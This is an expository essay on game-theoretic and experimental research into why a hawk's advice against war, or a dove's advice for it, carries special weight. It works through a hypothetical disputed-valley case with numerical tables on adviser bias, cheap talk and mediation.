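# Why advice against an adviser's known leaning carries special credibility in war decisions

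## The leader's problem: advice from people who want a particular answer

In arguments about war, a hawk is a person or party that tends to favour force, and a dove is one that tends to favour restraint. Advice against type is a recommendation that goes against the adviser's usual tendency, as when a hawk argues against an attack or a dove argues for one. Political scientists have held since the 1980s that such advice can be more credible than the same advice from someone else. A popular version of this idea is that only an anti-communist such as Richard Nixon could have opened relations with China. The scholarly version draws on research into why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off and how people with something to gain pass on what they know.

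In a hypothetical case, a neighbouring state has occupied a disputed valley, and the president of the country that lost it can attack or negotiate. If the neighbour's garrison would withdraw under attack, the president would recover the valley with little fighting. If it would resist, an attack would start a long war, which the valley is not worth. The president thinks the two are equally likely. The defence minister knows a good deal more, because she reads intercepted messages and has met the neighbour's generals, but she has also argued for force in every dispute of the past ten years. The president must decide how much weight to give her advice if she recommends an attack, and how much if she recommends against one.

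### What the leader does not know, and why it matters

The president lacks a fact about the neighbour's resolve, its willingness to fight rather than give way. Missing information of this kind can cause wars that both sides would have preferred to avoid. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) observes that fighting harms both sides, so some peaceful settlement should normally leave both better off. In his example, two players are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50 per cent chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69.

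If each player feels certain of winning, war looks worth $80 to both, and $100 can't be divided to give each of them $80. Fearon finds a similar case in 1904, when Russian leaders thought their forces could almost certainly beat Japan's, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once. These estimated chances of winning add up to far more than 100%. Russia believed that Japan would not dare to attack, so it refused any real compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it could hardly convince the Russians by saying so, since they had no reason to believe it.

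War can also start when the two sides agree about who would win. A state that is unsure how much its opponent minds the losses of war will often make a demand that risks war, because a larger demand gains it more if the opponent gives way.

Asking the opponent does not help much. A state that would back down gains as much from threatening war as a state that would fight, so the listener discounts threats from both. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but made little impression. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

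Fearon treats each state as a single actor. In a real government, ministers, generals and intelligence chiefs hold the knowledge, and the leader has to obtain it from them, so the same problem arises inside the government. In *Foreign Policy Appointments* (Malis 2024), a leader's appointee has expertise but also a bias that leads her to shade her advice towards or away from force. Turning to a political ally does not always solve this. In *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani 2025), a leader has one politically aligned adviser who knows less and another who knows more but has a stronger bias.

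### Two ways to be a hawk

A few terms from probability help show how far advice should move the president. A prior is the probability of a claim before new evidence or advice arrives, and the president's prior that the neighbour would fight is 50 per cent. Suppose an intercept shows the neighbour calling up its reserves. Suppose also that states that would fight do this in 60 per cent of such disputes, while states that would give way do it in 20 per cent, as a bluff. The evidence is then three times as probable if the neighbour would fight as if it would not, and this number, 60 divided by 20, is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the president's prior odds of 1 to 1 by 3 gives odds of 3 to 1, so the posterior, the probability after the evidence, is 75 per cent.

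Weaker sources move belief less. In an example from Kydd's (2003) study of mediation, *Which Side Are You On?*, the mediator's information is wrong four times in ten. That is a ratio of 1.5, which raises an even prior only to 60 per cent. A ratio of 1 leaves belief unchanged. The same arithmetic applies to advice as to intercepts. The weight of the minister's "don't attack" depends on how much more often the minister would say it to a president whose neighbour would fight than to one whose neighbour would not.

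An adviser's leaning is her tendency to favour force or restraint before she sees the evidence on the case at hand. It can come from preferences, as when she gains more from war than the leader does or minds its costs less. It can also come from prior beliefs, as when she wants what the leader wants but thinks that wars usually go well or that opponents usually back down.

Suppose the president and two hawkish ministers read the same intercept, which raises the president's estimate of the chance that the neighbour would fight from 50 to 75 per cent. The president would attack unless that chance were above 50 per cent, and so holds back. The first minister is a hawk by preference. She makes the same estimates as the president, but she would attack unless the chance were above 80 per cent, so she recommends attacking. The second minister is a hawk by belief. She has the president's 50 per cent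 threshold but starts with an estimate of 20 per cent. The intercept raises her odds from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43 per cent, so she also recommends attacking. Either minister would change her advice only if the evidence had a likelihood ratio above 4, and the intercept's is 3. The president therefore cannot tell from one honest recommendation which kind of hawk a minister is.

If everyone learned the neighbour's intentions for certain, the hawk by belief and the president would want the same thing. But the hawk by preference could still want a war that the president does not, even if they agreed about every probability.

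Advisers also differ in how hard they look for evidence. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, model an adviser who must work to find evidence and can then show it or hide it. An adviser with a different opinion from the decision maker's expects the evidence to change the decision maker's mind, so she searches harder. An adviser who differs only in preferences has no reason to expect the evidence to favour her. Both are tempted to hide evidence against the position they favour, and a decision maker who knows this will count it against that position when either presents no evidence.

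Scholars disagree about whether reasonable people can have different priors. Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi, for whom two fully rational people with the same information must reach the same probability. On that view, the minister's optimism reflects either something the president has not seen or a failure of reasoning. Che and Kartik let people "agree to disagree", and they point out that open disagreement is common and sometimes more plausible than a deep conflict over aims. The president should move some way towards the minister's 20 per cent before any intercept arrives if that estimate comes from ten years of watching neighbours back down, but not if it comes from temperament. In most real advisers, it probably comes from both.

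### When words cost nothing

The minister's advice in a closed meeting is usually cheap talk, meaning that she faces no direct penalty for what she says and the president cannot check it. The president should therefore believe her only if she has a reason to be truthful. The consequences of the president acting on her advice can give her that reason.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin 1996) illustrates the problem with a firm that wants to give a demanding job to an able worker and an easy job to a less able one. If the applicant, Sally, would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the firm can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the firm learns nothing from what she says. A minister who wants an attack regardless of the evidence is in the same position as this second Sally. She says "attack" in every case,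 so the likelihood ratio of her advice is 1 and the president learns nothing from it. Wolitzky (2024) gives the general rule in *Lecture 4*, his notes for an MIT course, that no information passes in any equilibrium if the sender always wants the same action.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. In the first version of the story, Sally's honesty and the firm's trust are an equilibrium, since a lie would only put her in the wrong job. But an equilibrium does not guarantee that people communicate. If the firm ignored everything Sally said, she would have no reason to talk sense, and the firm would be right to ignore her if she talked nonsense. Economists call this babbling, and it is always a possible equilibrium of cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin think it is an absurd prediction where interests agree, because listeners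 start from the ordinary meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe what was said.

Most advisers fall between Sally's two cases. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that a sender whose interests partly match the receiver's can still convey the range in which the truth lies, but nothing more exact. They also showed that, in one sense, talk becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences grow more alike. A president might believe a mildly hawkish minister who says that the risk is high, but have no reason to believe her if she says that it is 62 per cent. The theory assumes that people lie whenever it benefits them. Farrell and Rabin concede that real people seem to lie less than that, so a leader may learn more from a real minister than the theory predicts.

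### Who else is listening

If the minister speaks in public, or if somebody leaks her advice, the country's voters and the neighbour will hear it as well as the president. The president uses it to decide whether to attack. Voters, who have seen none of the intercepts, use it to judge whether the president is deciding well, and the neighbour uses it to work out whether the president will fight. A known hawk's advice not to attack could persuade voters that restraint is prudent, but it could also persuade the neighbour that it can safely keep the valley.

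Malis puts all three audiences into one model. The appointee advises the leader in private and can later protest in public by resigning, while a foreign government decides whether to provoke a crisis with that appointee in office. Private and public advice can differ widely. Malis recounts that Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, labelled his memoranda "draft recommendations" and revised them afterwards to match the president's decision, so anyone who read only the final version would have learned the president's view and nothing of McNamara's. Saunders (2018), in *Leaders, Advisers, and the Political Origins of Elite Support for War*, argues that advisers can give cues that rouse an otherwise inattentive public, and that leaders accommodate advisers to control which cues the public receives.

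Opposition politicians speak almost entirely in public. *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (Schultz 1998) models a government and an opposition party that both state publicly whether they support force, and a rival state that revises its beliefs in response. *Politics at the Water's Edge* (Ramsay 2004) adds that voters hear the same message as the rival, so the opposition cannot tailor its words to either. During the Berlin blockade of 1948, the Truman administration repeatedly sent Under-Secretary of State Lovett to the advisers of Thomas Dewey, the Republican presidential candidate, to secure Dewey's endorsement of its policy. Dewey had no power over that policy, but many people at the time believed his position would affect how the crisis ended.

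### Why not ask somebody neutral?

Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, argues that a biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation warns a leader about the harm a policy would do in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. This disputes the common-sense rule that a leader with a hawkish minister should consult someone neutral. Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state who tried to mediate between Britain and Argentina in 1982, expressed a similar view when he wrote that "the honest broker must, above all, be neutral". Myers bases the argument on a model that Randall Calvert published in 1985.

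Kydd reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. A mediator who cares only about preventing war has a motive to tell each side that the other will fight, whether or not it's true, because a side that believes this will make concessions. That makes the warning hard to believe. A mediator who wants the listener to get a good deal would say so if the opponent looked weak, so the listener can trust her when she warns that the opponent will fight. Haig correctly warned the Argentine junta that Britain would fight, but General Galtieri did not believe him. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin, whose government sympathised with Serbia, went to Belgrade for talks while NATO seemed to be preparing a ground invasion of Kosovo, and Slobodan Milosevic accepted NATO's terms.

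These cases support the argument less than they seem to. Haig admitted that he sympathised with Britain, so his failure is evidence against advisers who favour the other side but doesn't test neutral ones. Kydd also acknowledges a rival account of 1999, in which Russia had stopped siding with Milosevic and the threat of invasion mattered little.

The word "neutral" is also ambiguous. Kydd's neutral mediator does not care who gets the valley but does care about avoiding war, which makes her a dove when the choice is between attacking and holding back. An adviser with no leaning at all would share the president's prior and view of the costs. She would be honest, but she would say "don't attack" on any evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1, whereas the hawkish minister would need a ratio above 4. Her warning would therefore be weaker evidence against attacking than his.

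Kydd distinguishes Calvert's point about surprise from his own about honesty. Calvert's advisers make recommendations with fixed probabilities and have no motive to deceive, so the only issue is how much a leader can learn from an unusual recommendation. Kydd's mediators choose their words for effect. A leader has to consider both surprise and honesty, because a hawk's "don't attack" is surprising whenever the hawk's leaning is well known, but it is honest only if the hawk would not gain by saying it falsely.

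## The arithmetic of an unexpected recommendation

In *The value of biased information*, Calvert (1985) asked how a rational decision maker should use advice that may be wrong. In his model, advisers recommend each option with fixed probabilities, and the decision maker knows their bias and can allow for it.

An over-sensitive smoke alarm works the same way. Its ringing means little, because burnt toast sets it off, but its silence is good evidence that there is no fire. Ministers also have motives, but leaving these out makes it easier to see how much of the credibility of advice against type comes from probability alone.

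### How far each recommendation moves belief

Suppose the president now thinks an attack on the valley has a 60 per cent chance of success, and can consult a hawk, a neutral adviser or a dove. All three recommend attacking more often when the attack would succeed than when it would fail, so advice from any of them is informative. The figures below are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

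| Adviser | Says "attack" if it would succeed | Says "attack" if it would fail | Chance of success after "attack" | Chance of success after "don't attack" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 95% | 60% | 70% | 16% |
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 86% | 27% |
| Dove | 40% | 5% | 92% | 49% |

To see where the 16 per cent comes from, imagine 100 situations like this one. The attack would succeed in 60 of them and fail in 40. The hawk advises against attacking in 5 per cent of the 60, which is 3 cases, and in 40 per cent of the 40, which is 16 cases. She therefore gives 19 warnings, and the attack would have succeeded in 3 of those cases, or about 16 per cent.

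The neutral adviser gives 44 warnings, 12 of them mistaken, so a warning from him lowers the president's estimate of the chance of success to 27 per cent. The dove gives 74 warnings, 36 of them mistaken, so the president learns little from each one.

"Don't attack" has a likelihood ratio of 8 when it comes from the hawk (40 per cent divided by 5 per cent), 4 from the neutral adviser and about 1.6 from the dove. The ratios for "attack" are reversed, with 8 in favour of success when it comes from the dove and about 1.6 from the hawk.

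### What an adviser is worth

Advice can greatly change the president's beliefs and still be useless if the president would have made the same decision without it. To measure an adviser's usefulness, the president must therefore also assign values to the outcomes. Suppose a successful war has a value of 1, peace 0 and a failed war −0.5. Attacking is then better than peace whenever the chance of success is above one in three. Without advice, the president puts that chance at 60 per cent and would attack, with an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40.

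In every 100 decisions, following the hawk's 19 warnings prevents 16 failed wars, which saves 8, and 3 successful ones, which loses 3. That net gain of 5 raises the president's expected payoff by 0.05 per decision, to 0.45. The neutral adviser's warnings prevent twice as many failed wars (32, saving 16) but also 12 successful ones, for a net gain of 0.04 per decision. The dove's advice is worth nothing to this president, who attacks whatever the dove says, because the chance of success after a "don't attack" is still 49 per cent, well above the one-in-three threshold for attacking.

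These results change with the cost of failure.

| | Failed war costs 0.5 | Failed war costs 1 | Failed war costs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Hawk | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Dove | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

When failure does as much harm as success does good, the neutral adviser is best by a clear margin, although the hawk's warning is still twice as strong as his. The hawk endorses 24 failed wars in every 100 decisions, compared with 8 for the neutral adviser. When failure does eight times as much harm as success does good, the president would keep the peace without advice and would attack only if the chance of success were above 89 per cent. Only the dove's endorsement raises the chance that high. He recommends an attack in 26 cases out of 100, and 24 of those attacks succeed.

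Myers illustrated her argument with three historical decisions. In this numerical example, her claim that a biased adviser can provide a warning that a neutral one cannot is literally true only if the president is very keen to attack. If the loss from a failed war were just 0.25, attacking would be worthwhile at any chance of success above 20 per cent. The neutral adviser's warning would leave the president's estimate at 27 per cent, which is still high enough to attack, while the hawk's would lower it to 16 per cent and stop the attack.

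Myers also argues that such advice is especially important to leaders who have to answer for foreign policy mistakes. Suppose this accountability raises the president's loss from a failed war from 0.5 to 1. The gain from consulting the hawk then rises from 0.05 to 0.13, as Myers would expect, but the gain from consulting the neutral adviser rises more, from 0.04 to 0.20. Accountability gives a leader a good reason to want warnings, but at these figures it doesn't give a reason to prefer that they come from a hawk. Three historical cases are too few to settle which adviser an accountable leader should choose, because that depends on both how often each kind of adviser warns and how striking the warning is.

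### Why a leader might consult someone like-minded

When the cost is 0.5, the president leans towards attacking and the best adviser is the hawk; when it is 8, the president leans towards peace and the best adviser is the dove. This pattern underlies Calvert's most surprising conclusion, that in some reasonable circumstances a rational decision maker should practise selective exposure (seeking out sources that share one's own view) or "bolstering" (looking for support for a choice one already favours). Theories that stress the limits of human reasoning had assumed such behaviour from the start. Calvert derives it from the assumption that people make the best use of imperfect advice, without needing to assume that biased advice is cheaper or that people enjoy hearing it.

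The reason is easier to see if the three advisers read the same intelligence file and differ only in how good it has to look before they recommend an attack. The file might have any one of four grades.

| The file is | How often, if the attack would succeed | How often, if it would fail | Chance of success, given the file | Who recommends attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very encouraging | 40% | 5% | 92% | All three |
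| Encouraging | 40% | 15% | 80% | Hawk and neutral |
| Discouraging | 15% | 40% | 36% | Hawk only |
| Very discouraging | 5% | 40% | 16% | Nobody |

These figures produce exactly the recommendations in the first table. For instance, the hawk says "attack" on every file except the worst, which is 95 per cent of the time if the attack would succeed and 60 per cent if it would fail.

Suppose the president could read the file in person. If the loss from a failed war is 0.5, the president would attack whenever the chance of success is above 33 per cent, which means on every file except the very discouraging one. The hawk would recommend attacking on the same files. If the loss is 1, the president would attack above 50 per cent, the same threshold the neutral adviser uses, and if it is 8, the president would attack only on a very encouraging file, as the dove would advise. A president who hears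 only a recommendation therefore wants it from an adviser who would divide the files in the same way. On these figures, the best adviser is the hawk if the loss is between about 0.19 and 0.56, the neutral adviser from there up to 4, and the dove between 4 and 12. If the loss is below about 0.19 or above 12, no single recommendation from any of them would change what the president does.

Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, build on Calvert's model but make the adviser strategic, and they reach the same conclusion. In their model, a policy maker must decide whether to carry out a project whose net benefits only the adviser knows. The adviser recommends it if the benefits are large enough given the adviser's own predisposition. The policy maker's expected gain is greatest when the two have the same predisposition, because the adviser then recommends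 the project exactly when an informed policy maker would choose it.

Letterie and Swank add that if parliament has to approve the project and is more sceptical than the policy maker, the policy maker may need an adviser whose predisposition is closer to that of parliament's median member. The same trade-off appears in the valley example. Suppose parliament shares the president's 60 per cent prior but will approve a war only if the chance of success is above 80 per cent. The hawk's "attack" raises parliament's estimate to 70 per cent, which isn't enough. The neutral adviser's raises it to 86 per cent and the dove's to 92 per cent. So the adviser who most helps the president decide may be little use in persuading anyone else.

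### Is this an excuse for listening to friends?

Leaders already tend to consult people who agree with them, and they could easily use Calvert's result as an excuse. The arithmetic weakens that excuse, because all of the hawk's value comes from the 19 cases in 100 in which she advises against attacking. A president who attacks anyway in those cases gains nothing from consulting her.

Consulting the hawk does not make the president more hawkish on average. In 81 cases out of 100 she says "attack" and the president's estimate rises from 60 to 70 per cent. In the other 19 she advises against it and the estimate falls to 16 per cent. The weighted average is 60 per cent, where the president began.

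The averages don't show, though, that two people who each consult a like-minded adviser will often end up further apart in their views. Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, argues that it takes strong contrary evidence to overcome a strong prior, so people prefer like-minded advisers, who recommend the alternative only when the evidence for it is strong. But the advice they receive is then likely to reinforce what they already think.

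Suppose two cabinet members agree that a successful war is worth 1 and a failed war is worth −1, but one thinks an attack has an 80 per cent chance of success and the other thinks 20 per cent. On the figures above, the optimist's best single adviser is the hawk and the pessimist's is the dove. If the file is merely encouraging or discouraging, the hawk says "attack" and the dove says "don't attack". The optimist's estimate rises to 86 per cent and the pessimist's falls to 14, although both advisers read the same file. Such files turn up 55 per cent of the time whether or not the attack would succeed. Both listeners have reasoned correctly from the advice they heard, yet they disagree more than before. Suen finds that the preference for like-minded advisers also slows learning, and that the bias can become permanent if information is costly.

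The argument also assumes that the president hears only one adviser. If the president can hear two who rely on separate sources, their errors are independent. With a failed war counted as a loss of 0.5, two hawks are worth 0.47, a hawk and a dove 0.46, and two neutral advisers 0.50. When both neutral advisers warn against attacking, their combined likelihood ratio is 16 (4 times 4), twice that of a single hawk's warning. They both warn in 28 cases out of 100, compared with 19 for the single hawk. A president with time for a second independent opinion therefore has much less reason to want a hawk.

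Even with one adviser, the hawk beats the neutral adviser by little more than 0.01 when the cost of failure is 0.5. If the president has underestimated that cost and it is really 1, choosing the hawk loses 0.07. Leaders eager for war are probably more likely to make that mistake, so I would not put much weight on the hawk's advantage in practice.

### What people do when they can choose the source

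Experiments suggest that people often consult like-minded sources out of habit, even when a source with the opposite bias would be more useful. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018), in *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, asked 344 participants to guess the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of 20 green and orange balls. Participants knew how many balls of each colour the urn held. Before guessing, they chose one of two computerised advisers with opposite biases, knowing exactly how often each would mislead them.

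In some rounds the advisers gave false reports. The green-biased adviser always reported green balls correctly but reported 30 per cent of orange balls as green. The orange-biased adviser did the reverse. If 80 per cent of the balls are green, following the green-biased adviser leads to a wrong guess in 6 per cent of draws, which is 30 per cent of the 20 per cent that are orange. Following the orange-biased adviser leads to a wrong guess in 24 per cent, which is worse than the 20 per cent from always guessing green. An even-handed adviser that misreported 15 per cent of each colour would cause errors in 15 per cent of draws. Charness and colleagues point out that the intuition to "go with the neutral source" can therefore mislead.

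In other rounds the advisers never gave a false report but often gave none. Each revealed the ball's colour 70 per cent of the time when it was the adviser's favoured colour and 30 per cent of the time when it was the other. In these rounds, the adviser biased against one's prior is more useful. Somebody who would guess green anyway needs to know when the ball is orange, and the orange-biased adviser reveals that more often. If 80 per cent of the balls are green, that person guesses wrong in 6 per cent of draws with the orange-biased adviser and 14 per cent with the green-biased one.

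Whether a president inclined to attack should prefer a hawk therefore depends on how advisers handle unwelcome evidence. If they may recommend the wrong thing, the hawk can be the better choice. If they can't misstate the evidence but can leave documents out of a briefing, the dove is more useful, because he will include most of the documents that prove an attack would fail.

Participants chose the better adviser 64 per cent of the time when the advisers gave false reports, but only 52 per cent of the time when they withheld reports. In simple control problems, where both advisers leaned the same way and one was plainly more informative, participants chose correctly 89 per cent of the time, so they understood the task. Charness and colleagues found that as many participants always picked the like-minded adviser as followed the correct rule. Participants had no attachment to green or orange,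 and the prior changed from round to round, so the wish to protect a belief they cared about cannot explain the result. Many defended their rule of thumb with careful but mistaken reasoning about probability. A president's friends and political commitments could well strengthen this tendency.

Choosing the right adviser also helps little if people then disregard the surprising advice. Montanari and Nunnari (2023), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, tested this with 201 American participants and a similar task, in which "experts" either knew the ball's colour and reported it truthfully or knew nothing and named their favourite colour. A blue-biased expert who said "red" must therefore have known that the ball was red. This is the extreme case of advice against type, because the likelihood ratio is infinite. Yet participants whose prior favoured blue followed such advice only 83 per cent of the time.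 Participants' stated confidence also moved too little when an expert spoke against its own bias, and often moved too much when an expert spoke in line with it.

When both experts were equally reliable, participants in this experiment consulted the like-minded one in 66 to 70 per cent of decisions, which was the right choice. When the opposing expert was more reliable, they consulted that expert about 76 per cent of the time, whether the prior for blue was 60 or 80 per cent. With the 80 per cent prior this was a mistake, because even the more reliable expert's "red" was too weak to justify changing the guess. Participants in that condition did slightly worse than if they had guessed blue every time. They seem to have focused on which expert was more trustworthy and paid little attention to what they already knew.

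Other evidence is more encouraging. Calford and Chakraborty (2022), in *The Value of and Demand for Diverse News Sources*, gave participants signals with an obvious bias and found that 63 per cent corrected for it properly. The rest were split between correcting too little and correcting too much. So people can allow for a known bias, at least in a simple setting, but it would be unwise to assume that a leader will give a hawk's warning against war the full weight the arithmetic assigns it.

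### Dissent that never comes, or comes by accident

Advice from a hawk who recommends attacking on any evidence is worthless, as the previous section explained. Suppose instead that a hawk is nearly that extreme and says "attack" 99.9 per cent of the time when the attack would succeed and 99 per cent of the time when it would fail. Her "don't attack" has a likelihood ratio of 10, which makes it stronger evidence than the original hawk's. But she says it only about once in 217 decisions about war, so few presidents would ever hear it. If a failed war is valued at −0.5, consulting her raises the president's expected result only from 0.400 to 0.401.

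Rarity does not make a message informative either. If an adviser says "don't attack" at random one time in ten, the president will be surprised each time but learn nothing about the neighbour.

Real advisers probably make some errors, and even a low error rate makes a rare recommendation much less informative. Suppose the original hawk misreads the file in one case out of ten, and her recommendation in those cases is no better than a coin toss. Her correct warnings barely increase, from 16 to 16.4 per 100 decisions, while her mistaken warnings nearly double, from 3 to 5.7. The likelihood ratio of "don't attack" falls from 8 to 4.3, and the chance of success after hearing it rises from 16 to 26 per cent. The same rate of error reduces the neutral adviser's ratio only from 4 to 3.3, because he already gave more warnings and a few accidental ones make less difference.

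If a failed war has a payoff of −0.5, guessing in one case out of ten halves the value of the hawk's advice to the president. If she guesses in one case out of five, her warning lowers the chance of success only to 33 per cent. At that point the president is indifferent between attacking and holding back, so her advice has no value. A president who hears a hawk argue for restraint therefore has good reason to ask what in the file changed her mind.

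## When the adviser chooses words to get a result

A real defence minister, unlike Calvert's advisers, cares what the president does with her advice. If she can predict how the president will react to what she says, she can choose words that will produce the decision she wants, so the president has to interpret her advice with that in mind.

### How much an interested adviser can convey

Crawford and Sobel found that cheap talk carries less information as the speaker's interests move away from the listener's. A simple case shows why. Suppose the president has decided to reinforce the border and needs to know how many troops to send. The best number for the president could be anything from 0 to 100,000, all equally likely, and only the minister knows it. Whatever it is, she wants the president to send 10,000 more than that.

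If the president believed the adviser's exact figures, the adviser would add 10,000 to each. A president who expected this would subtract 10,000, and then she would have a reason to add 20,000, so no exact figure can be both honest and believed.

But she can honestly say "a small force" or "a large force". Suppose she says "small" whenever the right number is below 30,000. The president then sends the average for the range, which is 15,000 after "small" and 65,000 after "large". If the right number is exactly 30,000, she would like 40,000, which is 25,000 away from both, so she has no preference between them. She prefers 15,000 when the right number is lower and 65,000 when it is higher, so she has no reason to lie. If she wanted only 5,000 extra troops, she could distinguish three ranges, with boundaries near 13,000 and 47,000. If she wanted 25,000 extra or more, the president could learn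 nothing from her.

Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria always take this form under standard assumptions. Several can exist for the same two people, and babbling is the one with a single range. Under some further assumptions, the equilibrium with the most ranges is the one both sides would prefer before the speaker learns the facts. Kono and Kandori (2021) published a correction that fixed mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was right.

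Because the minister leans towards larger forces, her "large" covers 70,000 possible numbers, while her "small" covers only 30,000. Without her advice the president would have sent 50,000. Hearing "large" raises that number by 15,000, while hearing "small", the advice against her leaning, lowers it by 35,000. Calvert's advisers produced the same pattern because he gave them fixed rates of recommending each option, whereas here it follows from what the minister wants.

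### A yes-or-no decision

The decision to attack is closer to a yes-or-no choice, which is the kind Letterie and Swank model. A project (in the valley case, the attack) is worth p + θ to the leader and a + θ to the adviser, while doing nothing is worth 0 to both. θ (theta) stands for how well the project would go. Only the adviser knows θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −t and t. Everybody knows p and a, the leanings of the leader and the adviser.

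The adviser wants the attack if a + θ is at least 0, that is, if θ is at least −a. She says "yes" in those cases and "no" in the rest, because if the leader is going to follow her advice, a lie would bring about the decision she does not want. The leader can therefore infer from "yes" that θ lies between −a and t, with an average of (t − a)/2, and from "no" that it lies between −t and −a, with an average of −(t + a)/2. The leader adds p to the average and attacks if the total is above 0.

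The table gives the results for four advisers when t is 1 and p is 0.2. This leader leans slightly towards war and would attack without any advice, for an expected value of 0.20.

| Adviser's leaning (a) | How often "yes" | Average θ after "yes" | Average θ after "no" | Value of attacking after "no" | Leader's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.70 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.40 | −0.60 | −0.40 | 0.36 |
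| −0.5 | 25% | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.24 |
| −0.7 | 15% | 0.85 | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The less the adviser likes war, the stronger his "yes" but the weaker his "no". When an adviser with a leaning of −0.7 says "no", the leader still expects to gain 0.05 by attacking, so he ignores the advice. The same is true for every adviser whose leaning is below 2p − t, which is −0.6 here. Such an adviser's "yes" would be the strongest in the table, but it wouldn't change the decision. Since this leader would attack whatever he hears, the adviser has no reason to choose one answer over the other.

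The best adviser shares the leader's leaning, which is 0.2 here. The adviser at 0.8 also recommends attacks when θ is between −0.8 and −0.2, where attacking hurts the leader. The adviser at −0.5 prevents attacks when θ is between −0.2 and 0.5, where attacking would have helped the leader. With these figures, the loss from a mismatched adviser is a quarter of the square of the distance between the two leanings. A hawk at 0.9 and a dove at −0.5 are both 0.7 away from the leader, so they are equally useful.

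This is consistent with the finding that advice against type moves belief most. When choosing an adviser, a leader has to consider the many weak answers an adviser might give along with the few strong ones, but once the adviser has spoken, the leader only has to interpret that one answer. A leader can therefore appoint someone like-minded and still be more impressed when a dove in the cabinet supports an attack.

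The pattern reverses for a leader who leans towards peace. If p is −0.2, the leader ignores a "yes" from any adviser whose leaning is above 0.6. The hawk at 0.8 can therefore recommend war nine times in ten without causing one. A "yes" from the dove at −0.5 makes the attack worth 0.55 to the leader.

Letterie and Swank say their conclusions do not depend on θ being evenly spread or on the adviser knowing it exactly, but they assume the adviser cares little about the future. A minister who expects to serve for years might accept a decision she dislikes now so that the president will believe her next time.

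In the model, people other than the adviser also have a reason to misstate their leanings. Suppose parliament must approve the attack and its median member has a leaning of −0.5. She will vote for it only if the adviser's "yes" implies an average θ of at least 0.5, so the president needs an adviser whose leaning is 0 or lower. If she can persuade the president that her leaning is really −0.7, the president has to choose an adviser at −0.4 instead. That adviser's standard for saying "yes" is close to her own, and her expected gain rises from 0 to 0.06. Letterie and Swank conclude that the median member has an incentive to exaggerate her doubts, but no incentive to make her position seem uncertain.

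### A mediator who wants only peace

An adviser whose leaning is below −t opposes the attack no matter how well it would go, so nobody learns anything from his "no". Kydd argues that the same is true of a mediator who cares only about preventing war. He writes about mediators between states but notes that his model could equally describe an adviser, because mediators often advise one side to concede based on what they know about the other.

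In Kydd's model, two states dispute something worth 1. The holder has 0.6 of it and the challenger has 0.4. The holder proposes a new division, and the challenger accepts it or fights. The holder would win a war with a probability of 0.4 and would lose 0.3 in the fighting. War is worth 0.6 to the challenger, minus what it would lose in the fighting. Only the challenger knows that loss, which could be anything from 0 to 0.4. If it is below 0.2, the challenger is resolute, meaning it would rather fight than keep its present share. If it is above 0.2, the challenger would accept its present share. The holder thinks the two cases are equally likely. These and the other figures are the ones Kydd uses in his illustrations, and the results below come from putting them into his formulas.

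The holder could avoid war for certain by offering the challenger 0.6, but most challengers would settle for less. Without advice, the holder's best offer is 0.55, which carries a 12.5 per cent risk of war.

The mediator has evidence about the challenger that is right six times in ten, and she tells the holder that it points to either a resolute or an irresolute challenger. If she says "resolute" and the holder believes her, it raises its estimate of the chance that the challenger is resolute from 50 to 60 per cent and makes a larger offer. If she says "irresolute" and the holder believes her, it makes a smaller offer. The table shows what happens when she tells the truth and when she lies, assuming that the holder believes her.

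| Mediator's evidence | What she says | Share the holder tries to keep | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger irresolute | "Irresolute" (true) | 0.50 | 20% |
| Challenger irresolute | "Resolute" (false) | 0.42 | 3% |
| Challenger resolute | "Resolute" (true) | 0.42 | 5% |
| Challenger resolute | "Irresolute" (false) | 0.50 | 30% |

A mediator who wants only peace will always say "resolute", whatever her evidence, because saying it makes war less likely. The holder knows this, learns nothing from her, and goes back to offering 0.55 even when her warning is true.

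Kydd then lets the mediator care about how much the holder keeps. Her bias is 1 if she values the holder's share as much as the holder does, 0 if she does not care who gets what, and negative if she favours the challenger. Suppose the damage from war would lower her payoff by 0.3, as it would the holder's. If her evidence points to an irresolute challenger, telling the truth raises the risk of war from 3 to 20 per cent but lets the holder keep more if there is a deal. She will prefer to tell the truth only if her bias is above about 0.78.

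A credible mediator's bias also has an upper bound, at about 1.38. Above it, she would hide evidence that the challenger is resolute so that the holder stands firm, accepting a 30 per cent risk of war instead of 5 per cent. Kydd says she would have to be "more royalist than the king". The holder can believe a mediator only if her bias lies between the two bounds, because neither of her messages is informative unless it can trust both.

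Both bounds rise in proportion to what the mediator would lose from war. If she would lose 0.6, her bias would have to be between about 1.57 and 2.77. So a mediator who dreads war can still be believed if she cares enough about the holder's share to balance that dread.

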